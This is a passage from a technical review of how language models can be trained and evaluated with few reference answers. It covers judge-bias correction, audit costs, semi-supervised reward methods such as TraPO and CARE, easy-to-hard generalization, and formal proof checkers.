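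Most judges do worse than that. If the judge's 10 mistakes are 5 wrong answers accepted and 5 right ones rejected, each label used with the judge replaces only about 1.25 labels used without it. A judge that accepts everything would also be right 90% of the time and would save no labels.

In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found a savings factor above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In earlier studies that used this correction, the gain was rarely more than 50%, and a 50% gain saves a third of the labels.

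A frozen self-judge may do even worse. On questions with two options, the factor is at most 1.125 if the evaluated model gets right everything the judge does and more, which is roughly true of a policy that has improved on its frozen copy. The uncorrected verdicts can also rank models in the wrong order, because when a model fixes a mistake it shared with the judge, the judge marks the corrected answer wrong. In one test, GPT-4's labels ranked Claude Sonnet above versions of it whose mistakes the researchers had corrected.

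The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 20. Tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as Countdown puzzles or integrals, could therefore need far fewer labels. The theorem also doesn't cover Shen and colleagues' method, because it accepts some bias in exchange for less random error.

### What carries over to training

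The theorem is about measuring accuracy and doesn't establish how many references a model needs for training. A judge can measure accuracy poorly and still improve the policy, as GPT-4o did when it helped train a model that already outscored it on integrals.

In another respect, training is harder, because it needs a reward for each answer and prediction-powered inference only corrects an average. Knowing that the judge overestimates accuracy by 6 points doesn't reveal which answers it should have rejected. The correction also goes out of date as training changes the policy's answers.

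The limit does apply whenever a team needs to know how accurate its model is, for example to choose between two checkpoints or decide when to stop training. In self-evaluation, the judge often has no advantage over the policy, so the team still needs true labels for these decisions even if training uses none.

### The price of an audit

An audit of a self-judge can estimate its false-positive rate. For a rate f and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence, the number of labelled wrong answers needed is

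1.96² × f(1 − f) / m²

For a rate near 10% and a margin of 3 points, this comes to about 384. A margin of 5 points needs about 138, and a margin of 1 point about 3,460.

These have to be wrong answers, and people usually have to label right ones too in order to find them. The audit therefore becomes more expensive as the policy improves:

| Policy's accuracy | Answers to label for 384 wrong ones |
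|---|---|
| 50% | 768 |
| 60% | 960 |
| 90% | 3,840 |

At ten minutes each, 960 labels take 160 hours. Ten audits during a training run would take 1,600 hours if accuracy stayed at 60%.

If a rule can compare the answers, the team can reuse the same 960 questions with references for every audit and pay for them only once, as long as it keeps them out of training. For essays and research proposals, experts would have to read new answers for each audit.

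### A few references and many self-scored answers

Teams can also train on the questions that have reference answers and let the model score its own answers to the rest. Simply combining the two methods helps little. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different mixtures and averaged its scores on six maths tests.

| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
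| 45,000 without references (best method) | 38.3% |
| 1,000 with references | 39.4% |
| 1,000 with and 3,000 without, simply combined (best method) | 40.0% |
| 1,000 with and 3,000 without, chosen by TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 with references | 43.1% |
| 4,000 with and 12,000 without, chosen by TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 with references | 45.5% |

TraPO uses the questions that have reference answers to decide which majority votes to trust on the rest. It first trains the model only on the questions with references and records how the model's accuracy on them changes. For each of the other questions, it records how the share of answers that agree with the majority changes. It then trains on the questions where this share has changed in a similar way to accuracy. With 1,000 references, this method gave most of the benefit of writing 3,000 more.

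TraPO with 4,000 references scored lower than training with all 45,000 on AIME 2024 and AMC and tied on another test, although the abstract claims it won on every benchmark. The first 4,000 references raised the score by 24.1 points, and the other 41,000 added only 2.4. The model tested here also improved when trained on random rewards, so some of the 24.1-point gain may not have required correct answers. A test on Llama 3.1 8B is more reassuring, because training without references collapsed within tens of steps while TraPO kept improving.

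It also matters which questions get the references. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, let a training program request references for 20% of its questions. They measure the value of a reference by how much it would change the update:

value = ‖A − Ã‖

A is the list of advantages that the true answer would give, Ã is the list from the majority vote, and the bars denote the distance between them. If the vote is right, the distance is 0. For the eight answers to the bat-and-ball puzzle, where the vote reverses every advantage, the distance is 5.66, the highest possible for a group of eight. If all eight answers are wrong but two of them agree, it is 2.83. In that case, a reference would stop the model from learning a mistake, but there would be no right answer to reward.

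The program can't calculate this value before it has the reference, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it. Their method, CARE, keeps the questions where the vote is probably right, requests references for those where a correction would matter most, and drops the rest. The table gives average scores on six maths tests.

| Model | No references | 20%, chosen at random | 20%, chosen by CARE | All references |
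|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Reference answers for a random fifth of the questions helped very little, because the majority votes on the other four-fifths still led to collapse. Training on that fifth alone worked better. Some of CARE's advantage must therefore come from dropping doubtful questions, which requires no reference answers.

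*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026) uses references to learn how right and wrong answers differ in the model's internal activations, then relies on a majority vote only if its answers fit the pattern. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) compares this method with others on Qwen3-8B-Base. With references for 10% of the questions, GeoMin averaged 47.9% on maths tests and TraPO 43.8%. Majority voting without references scored 42.7%, and training with all the references scored 46.7%. Much the same group developed GeoMin, TraPO and *DE-Venus*, so an outside comparison would be useful.

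*DE-Venus* also reports a business case, in which a model predicts a loan applicant's credit limit. Every version of the model was trained on 500 labelled examples, and some were also trained on 1,000 unlabelled ones. With the score from labelled examples alone set at 100, adding the unlabelled examples with a majority vote or an entropy reward lowered the score to 97, while TraPO raised it to 111 and GeoMin to 114. The sample is small and the paper does not give the actual scores, but the pattern matches the one in mathematics, where unlabelled questions help only if something filters out the bad votes.

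Some rewards need labels. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check factual claims against a document, a task that needs expert labels. Three of its seven rewards require the true verdict. For unlabelled claims, it computes one of these three from the model's majority verdict instead, which should work best when the document clearly settles whether the claim is true.

### Easy references for hard questions

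If training on easy questions improved answers to hard ones, experts could write references only for the questions they find easy. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of maths problems with five difficulty levels. They used solutions to levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as unsolved. Their main idea was to apply what the judge, rather than the solver, learned from easy problems to hard ones. They trained a reward model to recognise correct steps and final answers on the easy problems, then used it to score solutions to the hard ones.

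Using this judge to choose among a model's solutions worked better than majority voting, including on the hard problems. Sun and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning with supervision from only the easy problems could beat training on final answers from all five levels. But the easy problems came with labels for each step, which provide more information per problem than a final answer does.

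*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* likewise found that models given easy examples did almost as well on hard questions as models given hard ones. But "easy" in these studies mostly meant easy for people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

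probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The difficulty estimates were only weakly related to school grade or question length, so problems that people call hard may include many that models usually answer correctly.

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. These results are a reason not to rely on easy references, but the models were trained to imitate answers, with only about 76 to 1,200 examples per level. Reinforcement learning may give different results.

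Studies of reinforcement learning disagree on whether training on easier problems improves performance on harder ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained with GRPO on 802 easier planning tasks also improved on harder ones, and GRPO transferred better than the other methods. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on easier problems failed to improve on harder ones, while those trained on the hardest levels could still solve the easy ones. Kordi and colleagues cite another study in which GRPO worked best on the hardest examples.

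Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much harder the harder tasks are and whether they use the same procedure. A longer plan may repeat steps the model has already learned, while a harder maths problem may need a new idea. For a team with a limited budget, buying references only for easy problems would be risky. It would do better to include some for problems at the edge of what the policy can solve, where its votes are also least reliable.

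### Feedback that needs no new references

Ordinary text contains a vast number of ready-made references. He et al. describe methods that hide the next word or passage, let the model reason about it, and reward a correct prediction. One method rewards the model according to how much its reasoning improved the prediction. Another has the model reconstruct its original input from its output, and a third turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice tests. These methods can use far more data than experts could write, but they reward matching what someone wrote, which may be neither true nor the best answer. Existing text also can't contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

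In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example of such problems. The first proof that solves one has no earlier proof to serve as its reference. But if a model writes the proof in Lean, a formal language for proofs, a program can check every step without relying on the model's evaluation of its own work.

A proof checker can provide a reward for any theorem that someone has stated in its language, whether or not anyone knows a proof. Fluent writing doesn't affect its result, and running it costs little compared with paying an expert. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, or the model may prove something else. With GRPO, the policy also learns nothing from the reward while every attempt fails, so it needs easier theorems first.

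Most tasks have no such checker because nobody can state success precisely enough for a program to test it. Mathematics has agreed rules for what counts as a proof, but there are no comparable rules for a good essay or a fair summary. Code falls in between. Tests take little compute to run, but someone has to write them, and they cover only the cases that person thought of. For other tasks, checking the answer requires facts from outside the computer. The real test of medical advice is the patient's outcome, which may take months to learn and depends on much besides the advice.
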